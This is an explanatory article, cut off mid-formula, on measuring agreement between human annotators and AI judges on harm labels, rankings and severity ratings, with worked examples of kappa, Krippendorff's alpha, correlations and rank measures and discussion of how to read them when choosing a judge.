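# Measuring agreement on rankings and ratings of harmful content, and reading the scores when choosing an AI judge

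## What agreement on safety labels is meant to show

Inter-annotator agreement is how closely people's labels match when they label the same material independently. In AI safety, the material is mostly text written by language models, and the labels record whether, or how badly, that text could harm someone. Developers use these labels to count harmful responses and train filters. Human labelling is slow and costs money, so researchers now give much of it to a judge, a language model or classifier that labels outputs in place of a person. To defend that choice, they usually cite an agreement score between the judge and a few people.

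*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a typical study of this sort. The researchers put about 6,000 prompts to seven freely downloadable models and collected 41,944 items, each consisting of one prompt and one response. A judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, labelled every response, and two people labelled 1,050 of them. The other 40,900 or so responses have only the judge's label, and how far those labels can be trusted depends on what the comparison with the human labels on the 1,050 can show.

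### The forms a label can take

The paper opens with an example prompt: how can I get into my neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password? Response A declines and offers help to a user who has lost access to their own network. Response B agrees and begins a list of steps. For the sake of the rankings, add an invented response C, which gives no steps but remarks that many people never change the password printed on the router. An annotator might label response B in any of these ways:

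| Format | Question for the annotator | Label for response B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict | Is the response harmful? | Yes |
| Severity scale | How harmful is it, from 0 (not harmful) to 3 (very harmful)? | 2 |
| Choice between two responses | Which is safer, A or B? | A is safer, so B loses |
| Full ranking | What is the order of A, B and C, from 1 (least harmful) to 3 (most)? | 3 (C gets 2, A gets 1) |
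| Verdict with a way out | Harmful, not harmful, or cannot assess? | Harmful, or "cannot assess" if the text breaks off after "Step 1" |

Even the yes/no verdict needs a rule for doubtful cases, and the rules in use conflict. The annotator guidelines in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), from an industry consortium, required a verdict of "unsafe or not" on everything, even garbled text, and reserved "unsafe" for responses containing something actually unsafe. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which describes a filter for medical answers, instead applies the label Unsafe when missing or conflicting information leaves a material safety concern unresolved. Two annotators could see the same thing in a doubtful response and still give it opposite labels because they followed different rules.

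Severity scales vary more. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), people used five levels, from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", defined by how lasting and how reversible the damage is. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses four levels, from Negligible to High, which combine the severity of the worst outcome with its likelihood. A moderately severe but unlikely harm is therefore "Low" on OpenAI's scale, while the five-level definitions leave out likelihood. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a large dataset for safety training, grades only answers already judged unsafe, as minor, moderate or severe.

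An annotator comparing two responses doesn't need all these definitions. In *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), the annotator gives the number of the safer response, 1 or 2, and a reason.

A "cannot assess" option combines different situations under one label. Experts in *AgentAuditor* (2025), which evaluates AI agents from records of their actions, could mark a record "ambiguous" when the behaviour was borderline, when reasonable people might tolerate different amounts of risk, or when the log cut off before the outcome. More information would resolve only the last of these. The option also changes which items count. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two specialists assessed 100 counselling dialogues, and the researchers left neutral verdicts out of the agreement calculation. That left 90 or 91 dialogues for each specialist and 86 for their consensus. The fourteen missing from the consensus are presumably harder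 than average, so the score applies to a somewhat easier set than the original 100. Mishra and colleagues similarly dropped 56 items on which the judge gave no clear label, though 56 out of 42,000 can hardly affect the result.

### Absolute labels and relative ranks

A yes/no verdict and a severity level are absolute because the annotator judges each response against a definition, regardless of the other responses. A choice or a ranking is relative, so it depends on which responses are compared. Response B is the most harmful of the three Wi-Fi answers, but it would be the least harmful if compared with two sets of bomb-making instructions. If the rules forbid ties, annotators must pick a "most harmful" response even from three polite refusals, so being ranked most harmful does not establish that a response is harmful.

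Some studies mix absolute and relative labels. Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, had seventeen pairs of students rank the responses of three small models to the same prompt. Students ranked the responses from 1 for the least harmful to 3 for the most, without ties, but gave 0 to any response they found not harmful. The meaning of "1" therefore depends on the other labels, since it marks the least harmful response in 1, 2, 3 but the most harmful in 0, 0, 1. Atil and colleagues concluded that the ordinary statistics for correlation and agreement did not fit such labels. From the zeros, they could still calculate something a pure ranking would not have given them, the share of responses that people found harmful, which was between 49% and 61% depending on the model.

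### Same label, same order, right label

Two annotators can be alike in more than one respect. Agreement, in the strict sense, means that they give the same labels. Association means that they put the items in the same order. Suppose a person and two judges score six responses on the 0-to-3 severity scale:

| Response | Person | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| R2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
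| R3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| R4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| R5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| R6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Judge X scores every response exactly one level too low, so none of its six labels match the person's. But it orders the responses perfectly. Six responses make fifteen pairs, the person gives different levels to the two responses in twelve of them, and judge X orders all twelve the same way as the person. Judge Y matches the person on four of the six labels, but it orders five of the twelve pairs the same way as the person, orders five the opposite way, and ties the other two, so it is useless for telling which responses are worse.

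The choice between the two judges depends on the job. Using judge X loses nothing if the goal is to put the worst responses at the top of a pile for human review. But if its ratings are used to block everything at level 2 or above, R2 and R4 will get through, and the person would have blocked both.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) describes a milder version of judge X. The three researchers trained small models to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement in bad habits, and had GPT-4.1-mini score how far each response gave in. They also rated 150 responses themselves, from 1 to 5, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, where 1 means an identical ranking. One researcher's ratings correlated with the average of the other two at 0.822. The judge's scores correlated with those same averages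 at 0.831, so it ordered responses about as well as a person did. However, its scores were lower than the researchers', averaging 1.7 against their 2.1 in therapy-style chats and 2.5 against their 3.3 where users asked for advice.

Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the judge can track relative changes in harm but not absolute levels. They add that a constant offset in its scores cancels out because their main measure is a difference between two groups of users. That is right if the offset is the same in both groups, but their check barely tests this, since 142 of the 150 responses they rated came from one group.

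People show the same pattern among themselves. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) asked four evaluators with experience of disability to rate 175 prompts from 1 to 5. The evaluators' median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the twelve harm categories almost identically (a correlation of 0.99). That correlation uses averages over at least ten prompts per category, which hides a good deal of disagreement about individual prompts.

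Agreement does not show that labels are valid, meaning correct given what they are supposed to measure. Suppose a careful reading of the policy behind the six-response table would put every response at judge X's level. Then the person would be wrong on all six responses, and the columns would not show this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, notes that high agreement can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, compares this to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong.

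### No answer key

A thermometer can be checked against a more accurate one, but most harm labels have no equivalent standard. People judge whether response C is harmful, guided by a written definition, whereas an arithmetic problem has an answer whatever anyone thinks of it.

Whether content is harmful depends partly on facts that could be checked, such as whether a set of instructions would work. Researchers often leave these facts out on purpose. Annotators for *Aya Model* (2024), a multilingual language model, were told not to worry about technical correctness, so a bomb recipe with the wrong ingredients still counted as harmful. Atil and colleagues excluded false information from their criteria because fact-checking was too difficult. The remaining criteria are almost entirely matters of judgment, so researchers measure agreement between judgments, where in other fields they would measure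 accuracy.

In practice, researchers use annotators' labels to make an answer key. The label they treat as correct for an item, called the gold label, is usually a majority vote or an expert's decision. In *SHARD* (2026), three crowd workers compared each pair of responses, and the majority's choice served as the reference for the judge. *DisaBench* used expert judgment. Two annotators marked each of 525 responses harmful or safe, and a fifth rater decided the 143 on which they differed, calling 57 of them harmful. The two annotators had agreed on "harmful" for only about 67 responses, so the fifth rater decided nearly half of the roughly 124 harmful gold labels.

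A dataset's gold labels hide this disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) lists items from BeaverTails, a widely used dataset, on which annotators came within a percentage point of an even split. BeaverTails still gives each item a single "ground truth" label, Safe for one and Unsafe for another. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled prompts from a different dataset, and 27.5% of the prompts received a different yes/no label. That figure is too high to generalise from, because the researchers deliberately picked borderline prompts that a strong classifier got wrong, but on such prompts the label depends heavily on who assigns it.

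Agreement also depends on the policy behind the labels. *CourtGuard* (2026) relabelled answers from *PKU-SafeRLHF* under a stricter policy, and labels flipped mainly where a response used a neutral tone to give facts useful for causing harm. The original annotators had asked whether the response neutralised the risk, while the new policy considered whether it could enable harm. Both sets of labels can be right under their own policies, and a judge that scores 95% against one may do much worse against the other.

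### Who is compared with whom

Without an independent key, every score compares annotators with annotators, and it matters who they are.

Comparing two people's labels shows whether the definition is clear enough for them to apply it alike. It also gives a first idea of what to expect from an AI judge. In the Wi-Fi study, two people agreed on 92.57% of the 1,050 items and disagreed on 78. The first person marked 161 items as harmful and the second marked 103, so only the first flagged 68 of the disputed items and only the second flagged the other 10. Careless mistakes would have been split more evenly. It is much more likely that the two people had different thresholds for harm, which the agreement percentage alone does not show.

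Comparing a judge with a person shows whether the judge reproduces that person's labels under those instructions. The judge in the same study agreed with the first person on 95.43% of items and with the second on 92.57%, which is also how often the two people agreed with each other. By that standard it did very well. But it flagged 163 items, almost the same number as the first person. If the second person has the better idea of what counts as harm, the judge flags over 50% more items than it should, and the study cannot show which person has the better idea.

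The direction of the errors also matters. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini matched a consolidated human label on 93% of 200 responses. In 13 of the 14 mismatches, the judge called an unsafe response safe.

Comparing judges with one another is cheap because it needs no human labels, but the results can overstate how well the judges agree with people. Atil and colleagues compared three large models from 2024 with one another and with the students, using a ranking similarity score from 0 to 1. The judges scored between 0.70 and 0.79 with each other but only 0.53 to 0.60 with the students, and all three found fewer harmful responses than the students did. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that two judges can share a bias, and their agreement then makes the biased ratings look correct.

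Disagreement between judges is easier to interpret than agreement, because if two judges give different yes/no verdicts on a response, at most one can match the person's. When the small models answered a question about how to rob someone in New York, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the three responses in the same order as the students, while Llama 3.1 70B ranked them in the reverse order. A researcher with no human labels would still have known that one of those rankings was badly off, but not which one.

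## Agreement on ratings, corrected for chance

For yes/no labels, every common agreement score comes from the same four counts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, work through an invented example of 100 items. Their labels record whether a response meets some criterion. Let the criterion be that the response is harmful:

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: not harmful | Total |
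|---|---|---|---|
| Person: harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Person: not harmful | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If the person is right, the judge missed 10 harmful responses and raised 20 false alarms.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two labels match. Here it is (40 + 30) / 100 = 0.70. Researchers who treat the person's labels as correct call this number accuracy.

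Some of those matches would occur even if neither annotator had read anything. In their survey of agreement measures, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out that two people who pick labels at random agree half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. Raw agreement also rises when one label is much more common than the other. Two studies that both report 70% agreement may therefore differ in how much of it is due to chance.

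The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Cohen defined expected agreement as the agreement two annotators would reach if each kept their own rate of "harmful" labels but assigned the labels without looking at the items. The person labels 50% of items "harmful" and the judge labels 60%, so both would label an item "harmful" 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the time and "not harmful" 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of the time. Expected agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.400, which means the pair achieved 40% of the agreement available above chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

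An example from Artstein and Poesio has the same raw agreement, 0.70, but one annotator uses the more common label 60% of the time and the other uses it 70% of the time. Expected agreement rises to 0.54 and kappa falls to 0.348. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large study of language models as judges, introduces the term "kappa deflation" for the difference between raw agreement and kappa, which is 0.30 in the first example and about 0.35 in the second. The effect follows directly from Cohen's formula and becomes extreme when harmful items are rare.

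Cohen's kappa requires exactly two annotators who both label every item. It counts all disagreements equally, which makes no difference for yes/no labels but matters a great deal on a severity scale.

### More than two annotators

Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, handles any fixed number of labels per item. Suppose three people label six responses, which get 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 "harmful" votes. Each response has three pairs of labels, all of which match if the vote is unanimous and only one of which matches if it splits two to one. Observed agreement is the average over the responses, (1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 0.778. In general, if n of an item's R labels fall on a given level, that level contributes n(n − 1) / [R(R − 1)] to the item's agreement.

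Fleiss pooled all the annotators' labels to calculate the expected agreement. Six of the 18 labels are "harmful", so two labels drawn at random would match with probability (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 0.556. The rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's, and the result is (0.778 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556) = 0.5.

Fleiss' kappa calculates expected agreement from the pooled labels of all annotators, so it ignores whether one annotator is stricter than another. Artstein and Poesio explain that its name is misleading, because Fleiss generalised Scott's pi, an older coefficient that pools the labels of two annotators, and not Cohen's kappa. In the 100-item table, 55% of the pooled labels are "harmful", so expected agreement is 0.505 and Scott's pi is 0.394, compared with 0.400 for Cohen's kappa. Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels on every item, but different people can label different items. Like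 Cohen's kappa, it counts all disagreements equally.

Artstein and Poesio recommend choosing between pooled and separate rates by purpose, and pooling when researchers want to know whether other annotators with the same instructions would reproduce the labels. For that purpose, a difference between two annotators' rates counts as disagreement, but Cohen's formula partly offsets it by lowering the expected agreement, which raises the score. This argument fits an AI judge less well than human labellers, who are more or less interchangeable, because the same judge will go on to label all the remaining items. Separate rates therefore seem reasonable when comparing a judge with a person. The choice seldom changes the score much, and it matters less as the number of annotators grows.

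### Near misses on a severity scale

On a scale from 0 to 3, a judge that gives 2 where a person gave 3 has made a smaller error than one that gives 0. Cohen's weighted kappa, from 1968, takes this into account by assigning a penalty to each kind of disagreement:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average expected penalty)

With linear weights, the penalty is the number of levels between the two labels, and with quadratic weights it is the square of that number. The expected penalty depends on how often each annotator uses each label, as in ordinary kappa. If every mismatch has a penalty of 1, the formula reduces to ordinary kappa.

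On the six responses in the previous section, judge X always rated one level below the person, while judge Y matched the person on four and was off by two levels on the other two.

For judge X, the observed linear penalty is 1 on every response. The person used levels 1, 2 and 3 twice each, and judge X used 0, 1 and 2 twice each. Pairing their ratings at random gives nine equally likely combinations, with an expected penalty of 11/9. Linear weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1 / (11/9) = 0.182. Squaring the gaps leaves the observed penalty at 1 but raises the expected penalty to 21/9, so quadratic weighted kappa is 0.571.

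Judge Y makes two errors of 2 levels each, so its average gap over the six responses is 0.667. The gap expected by chance is 8/9, which gives a linearly weighted kappa of 0.25. Quadratic weights square the gaps, so each error counts as 4 and the average penalty is 1.333. That equals the penalty expected by chance, so quadratically weighted kappa is 0, even though the other four ratings match.

Both sets of weights space the levels evenly, so the step from "not harmful" to the mildest harm counts as much as the step between the two worst levels. A developer who blocks everything above 0 would consider the first step far more important. Researchers can choose other weights to reflect this, but a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless they report the weights.

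### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha combines these extensions. It works with any number of annotators, it accepts missing labels, and the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two levels:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is the average distance between two labels drawn from the pool of all labels, regardless of who gave them. Alpha is therefore close to Fleiss' kappa when the labels are yes/no and none are missing. The only difference is that alpha never pairs a label with itself, which matters in small samples. Rao and Callison-Burch give the exact relation as alpha = Fleiss' kappa + (1 − Fleiss' kappa) / (total number of labels). For the three people and six responses, that is 0.5 + 0.5/18 = 0.528. With 100 items and three annotators, the two usually differ by about 0.001, so there is no point in reporting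 both.

James describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two annotators with complete labels. Strictly, alpha approaches Scott's pi. In the 100-item table, alpha is 0.397, which falls between kappa and pi.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, explains how to handle missing labels. The calculation uses every pair of labels on the same item, weighted so that each label counts once, and leaves out items with only one label because they have no pairs. In his example, four annotators label twelve items. Seven of the 48 possible labels are missing, and one of the remaining 41 is the only one on its item, so the calculation uses 40.

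This flexibility is one reason *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of how consistently language models judge, used alpha. But the formula doesn't account for why a label is missing. In the three-person example, one person disagreed with the other two about the second response. If that person had skipped it, there would be 17 labels, 6 of them "harmful", and only the third response would still divide the annotators. Observed disagreement would be 2/17 = 0.118, expected disagreement would be (2 × 6 × 11) / (17 × 16) = 0.485, and alpha would rise from 0.528 to 0.758. One label has this much influence only because the sample is tiny, but alpha also comes out too high in large samples if annotators skip the items they find hard.

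Alpha can use a different distance for each type of scale. The nominal distance is 0 for a match and 1 for any mismatch. The interval distance is the squared difference between the levels, as in quadratic weights. The ordinal distance is the square of the number of labels from one level to the other, including both ends, minus half the labels at the two ends. Together, the person and judge X used level 0 twice, level 1 four times, level 2 four times and level 3 twice. The distance between 0 and 1 is therefore (2 + 4 − 3)² = 9, and the distance between 1 and 2 is (4 + 4 − 4)² = 16. The ordinal distance doesn't assume that the levels are evenly spaced, but it depends on the sample, so the same disagreement may have a different weight in the next batch of responses.

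Here are all the scores for the two judges against the person:

| Coefficient | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.286 | 0.500 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.182 | 0.250 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.571 | 0.000 |
| Alpha, nominal | −0.269 | 0.542 |
| Alpha, ordinal | 0.528 | 0.083 |

Judge Y scores higher on the coefficients that count only exact matches, and judge X scores higher on those that penalise large errors most. In Krippendorff's twelve items, alpha similarly rises from 0.743 with nominal distances to 0.815 with ordinal distances and 0.849 with interval distances. About three quarters of the disagreement in those items is between neighbouring levels.

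Weighted kappa and ordinal alpha also differ on real data. In *RECOM* (2026), three language models rated 10,000 items based on answers to Reddit questions. On relevance, ordinal alpha was 0.898, lower than the quadratic kappa for any pair of models (0.906 to 0.940). On faithfulness, alpha was 0.853, inside the range of the pairwise kappas (0.796 to 0.880). There is no simple way to convert one into the other, so an alpha from one study isn't directly comparable with a weighted kappa from another.

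*Rating Roulette* also used alpha to compare a judge with itself over repeated runs. A high score on that test does not rule out bias, since a judge that always picks the first response would make the same choices on every run. *Reliability without Validity* reports that a judge can score above 0.95 and still have a severe position bias, meaning that it favours a response because of where it appears in the prompt.

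### Five names for one number

Studies often report correlations next to kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch show that, for yes/no labels, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all equal, as long as each annotator uses both labels. Otherwise the formulas divide by zero.

For the 100-item table, phi is

(40 × 30 − 10 × 20) / √(50 × 50 × 60 × 40) = 1000 / 2449 = 0.408

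Pearson's formula reduces to this when the labels are 0 and 1, and the Matthews coefficient is another name for it. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to ranks. The 50 responses the person rated "not harmful" tie at rank 25.5 and the 50 rated "harmful" tie at 75.5, so ranking only replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers, which leaves the correlation unchanged.

Kendall's tau-b is based on pairs of responses. In 40 × 30 = 1200 pairs, the person and the judge agree on which response is harmful, and in 10 × 20 = 200 pairs they choose opposite responses. The person rates one response harmful and the other harmless in 50 × 50 = 2500 pairs, and the judge does so in 60 × 40 = 2400. Tau-b is (1200 − 200) / √(2500 × 2400), which is 0.408 again.

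A paper that reports three of these correlations for yes/no labels therefore provides no more evidence than if it had reported one. On a severity scale, the correlations generally differ, and each may add information.

Kappa has the same numerator as phi but a different denominator, and in this example it equals 1000 / 2500. The 2500 is the average of two products. The first is the person's "harmful" total times the judge's "not harmful" total (50 × 40 = 2000), and the second is the judge's "harmful" total times the person's "not harmful" total (60 × 50 = 3000). Phi uses the square root of 2000 × 3000, which is about 2449. The average of two positive numbers is never smaller than the square root of their product, so kappa is never farther from zero than phi. The denominators are equal only when the judge and the person apply "harmful" at the same rate.

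Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the gap between kappa and phi measures how far the judge's flagging rate differs from the person's. This is true of the ratio between them, which depends only on the two rates, but the difference also depends on the size of phi. If a judge labels at random, kappa and phi will typically both be near 0, and so will their difference, even if the judge flags 90% of responses and the person flags 10%.

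The gap between kappa and phi is also easy to overlook when it matters. In the Wi-Fi study, one person flagged 15.3% of the responses and the other only 9.8%, but kappa (0.664) and phi (0.686) differ by just 0.022.

Older work makes a seemingly opposite complaint, discussed at length by Artstein and Poesio, that kappa rewards annotators for having different rates. If raw agreement stays the same while the rates move apart, expected agreement falls and kappa rises above Scott's pi. Both claims are correct because they compare kappa with different things. When agreement is better than chance, kappa lies between pi and phi, or equals both if the rates are the same. In the 100-item table, pi is 0.394, kappa is 0.400 and phi is 0.408.

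### Missed harm and false alarms

Now compare the judge in that table with a more lenient one, using the same person's labels:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 40 | 30 |
| Harmful, missed | 10 | 20 |
| Not harmful, flagged | 20 | 10 |
| Not harmful, passed | 30 | 40 |
| Raw agreement | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Phi | 0.408 | 0.408 |

As a filter, the lenient judge would let through twice as many harmful responses as the strict judge, but their scores are identical because the formulas are symmetric. Rao and Callison-Burch note that exchanging the number of missed responses with the number of false alarms, which amounts to swapping the person and the judge, changes none of the coefficients. Swapping the labels "harmful" and "not harmful" also changes none of them, and this swap turns the strict judge's counts into the lenient judge's.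 Fleiss' kappa and alpha have the same symmetries for yes/no labels.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing the four counts, or at least precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. A developer can use these figures to choose between the strict judge, which has 67% precision and 80% recall, and the lenient judge, which has 75% precision and 60% recall.

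Kappa alone doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), three models judged responses to users who showed signs of psychosis, on criteria such as whether the response validated a delusion. Kappa with the human clinical consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi, and it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on the model and the criterion. The researchers preferred kappa to the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, because they expected most labels to be negative. A developer choosing a judge for this job would most want to know whether Kimi missed dangerous responses or objected to acceptable ones, but a kappa of 0.56 is compatible with either.

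### What published studies report

Rao and Callison-Burch examined 24 papers on language models as judges, 21 of them from 2023 or 2024. They class eleven as mainly about graded scores, seven as choices between two responses, three as yes/no labels, two as panels of several judges, and one as a mixture of label types. The measures reported mostly follow the type of label. Papers with graded scores tend to report several correlations together, and those with yes/no labels or choices tend to report accuracy, agreement, win rates, F1 or kappa.

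None of the 24 papers in the survey's table reports several of the five equivalent correlations on raw yes/no labels. CheckEval comes closest, but although its judge answers yes/no questions, the researchers add up the answers into ratings before calculating correlations. The warning about redundant correlations is mathematically correct, but the survey contains no evidence that the mistake is common.

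The survey's findings on ties, refusals, invalid outputs and "not enough information" verdicts are more worrying. Some papers exclude these and others merge them into a valid label, but hardly any present either as a deliberate choice. One of the 24 papers, RAGAS, mentions insufficient information in its prompts but does not report it as a separate result.

Reporting several measures can still be worthwhile when they give different information. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha for all its judges together, Cohen's kappa for each pair, and raw agreement. Alpha summarizes agreement in one number, the pairwise kappas can show which judges disagree with the rest, and raw agreement helps when nearly every label is the same, which makes alpha and kappa hard to interpret.

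### Three ways to handle "cannot assess"

Rao and Callison-Burch use a second invented table to show what happens when both annotators can decline to give a verdict. With the labels renamed as before, it looks like this:

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: not harmful | Judge: cannot assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: harmful | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Person: not harmful | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Person: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

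There are three common ways to score it, and each answers a different question:

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 70 | 0.714 | 0.417 | When both give a verdict, do they give the same one? |
| Count as not harmful | 100 | 0.700 | 0.394 | Does the judge flag the responses that the person flags? |
| Keep as a third class | 100 | 0.600 | 0.370 | Do they also agree on which responses they can't assess? |

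Excluding these items gives the highest kappa here, but the score covers only 70% of the responses, and in practice those are likely to be the easier ones, as with the counselling dialogues in *MHSafeEval*. A study that excludes items should therefore report how many, because a kappa of 0.7 with 40% abstentions is not comparable with a kappa of 0.7 with 5%, as Rao and Callison-Burch point out. Coverage should be counted directly from the table. Their formula multiplies the two annotators' answering rates, which would give 64% here, since each abstained on 20% of items. The true figure is higher, at 70%, because the two abstained together on ten items.

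Counting "cannot assess" as "not harmful" scores an abstention the same as a judgment that the response is safe. This is right if the finished system will show users the responses that the judge can't assess. If the system will block those responses, "cannot assess" should count as harmful, as unresolved concerns do in the medical filter described earlier. Kappa for the same table would then be 0.341. If a person will review those responses, neither way of counting describes the system well, and it makes more sense to report the share of abstentions along with the agreement on the remaining items.

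Keeping a third class preserves all the information, but the researcher must again decide how far apart the classes are. Ordinary kappa penalises "harmful" against "cannot assess" as heavily as "harmful" against "not harmful". A researcher could instead place "cannot assess" halfway between the two verdicts and use linear weights, which in this table only changes kappa from 0.370 to 0.368. The five correlations also stop being equal. Even with the halfway placement, Spearman's and Pearson's generally differ unless "harmful" and "not harmful" are equally common.

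Placing a response halfway between harmless and harmful makes sense if it is borderline, but much less if it breaks off before the outcome, because the missing part could have been entirely harmless or the worst in the dataset. No single set of weights fits a label that covers both cases, such as "ambiguous" in *AgentAuditor*.

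## Agreement on rankings

Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho are equal on yes/no labels but usually differ on rankings. Suppose a person and a judge each rank five responses from most to least harmful. The person's order is a, b, c, d, e, and the judge's is b, a, c, e, d, which swaps the top two responses and the bottom two.

### Four measures on one example

Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall published in 1938, looks at every pair of responses. A pair is concordant if both annotators put the same response first, and discordant if they put different ones first:

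tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs)

Five responses make ten pairs. The annotators order two pairs differently (a and b, d and e) and the other eight alike, so tau is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.60. If there are no ties, (1 + tau) / 2 is the share of pairs they order alike, which is 80% here.

Spearman's rho depends on how far each response moves between the two rankings. For n responses without ties, the formula is

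rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / [n(n² − 1)]

Four responses move by one place and c does not move. The sum is therefore 4, and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.80.

Kendall's W handles any number of annotators at once. It starts from the total of the ranks that each response received. If the annotators agree, these totals are far apart, and if they don't, the totals bunch together. With m annotators, and S for the sum of the squared distances between the totals and their mean,

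W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

The totals for a to e are 3, 3, 6, 9 and 9, with a mean of 6, so S is 36 and W is 432/480 = 0.90. W is also a rescaled average of rho over all pairs of annotators, equal to [1 + (m − 1) × average rho] / m. For two annotators, W is (1 + rho) / 2, so reporting both W and rho adds no information.

The last measure compares the top of the two lists at every depth:

| Depth | Person's top | Judge's top | Overlap |
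|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | 0/1 = 0 |
| 2 | a, b | b, a | 2/2 = 1 |
| 3 | a, b, c | b, a, c | 3/3 = 1 |
| 4 | a, b, c, d | b, a, c, e | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | a, b, c, d, e | b, a, c, e, d | 5/5 = 1 |

The mean of the five overlaps is 0.75. Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, is a weighted version of this mean.

The same two rankings therefore score 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 or 0.75, depending on the measure. The measures also react to different kinds of error. Here are some other orders that the judge could have given, compared with the person's a, b, c, d, e:

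| Judge's order | Tau | Rho | W | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b a c d e (top two swapped) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| a b c e d (bottom two swapped) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| b a c e d (both swaps) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| b c d e a (worst response put last) | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| e d c b a (reversed) | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Average over random orders | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

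Tau, rho and W are the same whether a judge swaps two responses at the top of the ranking or at the bottom. Mean overlap is lower for the swap at the top, because a mistake there affects the shortest lists, where one wrong response can be the whole list. Mean overlap therefore suits a team that has time to review only the worst few responses. Rho squares the difference between each response's two ranks, so it falls further than tau when a judge puts the most harmful response last and keeps the others in the right order.

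### What random rankings score

The bottom row of the table shows that random rankings average different scores on different measures. If the judge ranks at random, each pair is as likely to be discordant as concordant, so tau averages 0, and so does rho. If annotators rank at random, W averages 1/m, because the average rho in its formula is 0. This is 0.50 for two annotators, 0.20 for five and 0.11 for nine. A W of 0.50 is therefore no better than chance for two annotators but shows real agreement among nine, provided they ranked enough responses.

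If one of two rankings of n responses is random, their top d responses have, on average, a fraction d/n in common. Averaging over all depths gives an expected mean overlap of (n + 1) / (2n), which is 0.60 for five responses and 0.67 for three. The example's 0.75 is therefore only 0.15 above the overlap expected by chance. Correcting for chance as kappa does gives (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375.

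Random rankings have an average tau of 0, but a single random ranking can score far from 0. Three responses have six possible orders. Compared with the person's order, one gives a tau of 1, two give 1/3, two give −1/3 and one gives −1. A judge ranking at random would therefore score at least 1/3 half the time and get a perfect score one time in six. With five responses, 14 of the 120 possible orders give a tau of at least 0.60, so a judge ranking at random would do at least as well as the one in the example about 12% of the time.

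A tau from one prompt with three responses is therefore close to meaningless, but an average over many prompts can be informative. Random taus for three responses have a standard deviation of 0.64, so their average over 1,000 prompts would have a standard error of only 0.02. Even an average tau of 0.1 would then be clearly better than chance.

### Rank-biased overlap

Tau, rho and the ordinary form of W all require the annotators to rank the same items. Search engines don't do this, since two engines can return different pages for the same query, and nobody reads either list to the end. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, proposed RBO for such lists. If A(d) is the overlap at depth d, then

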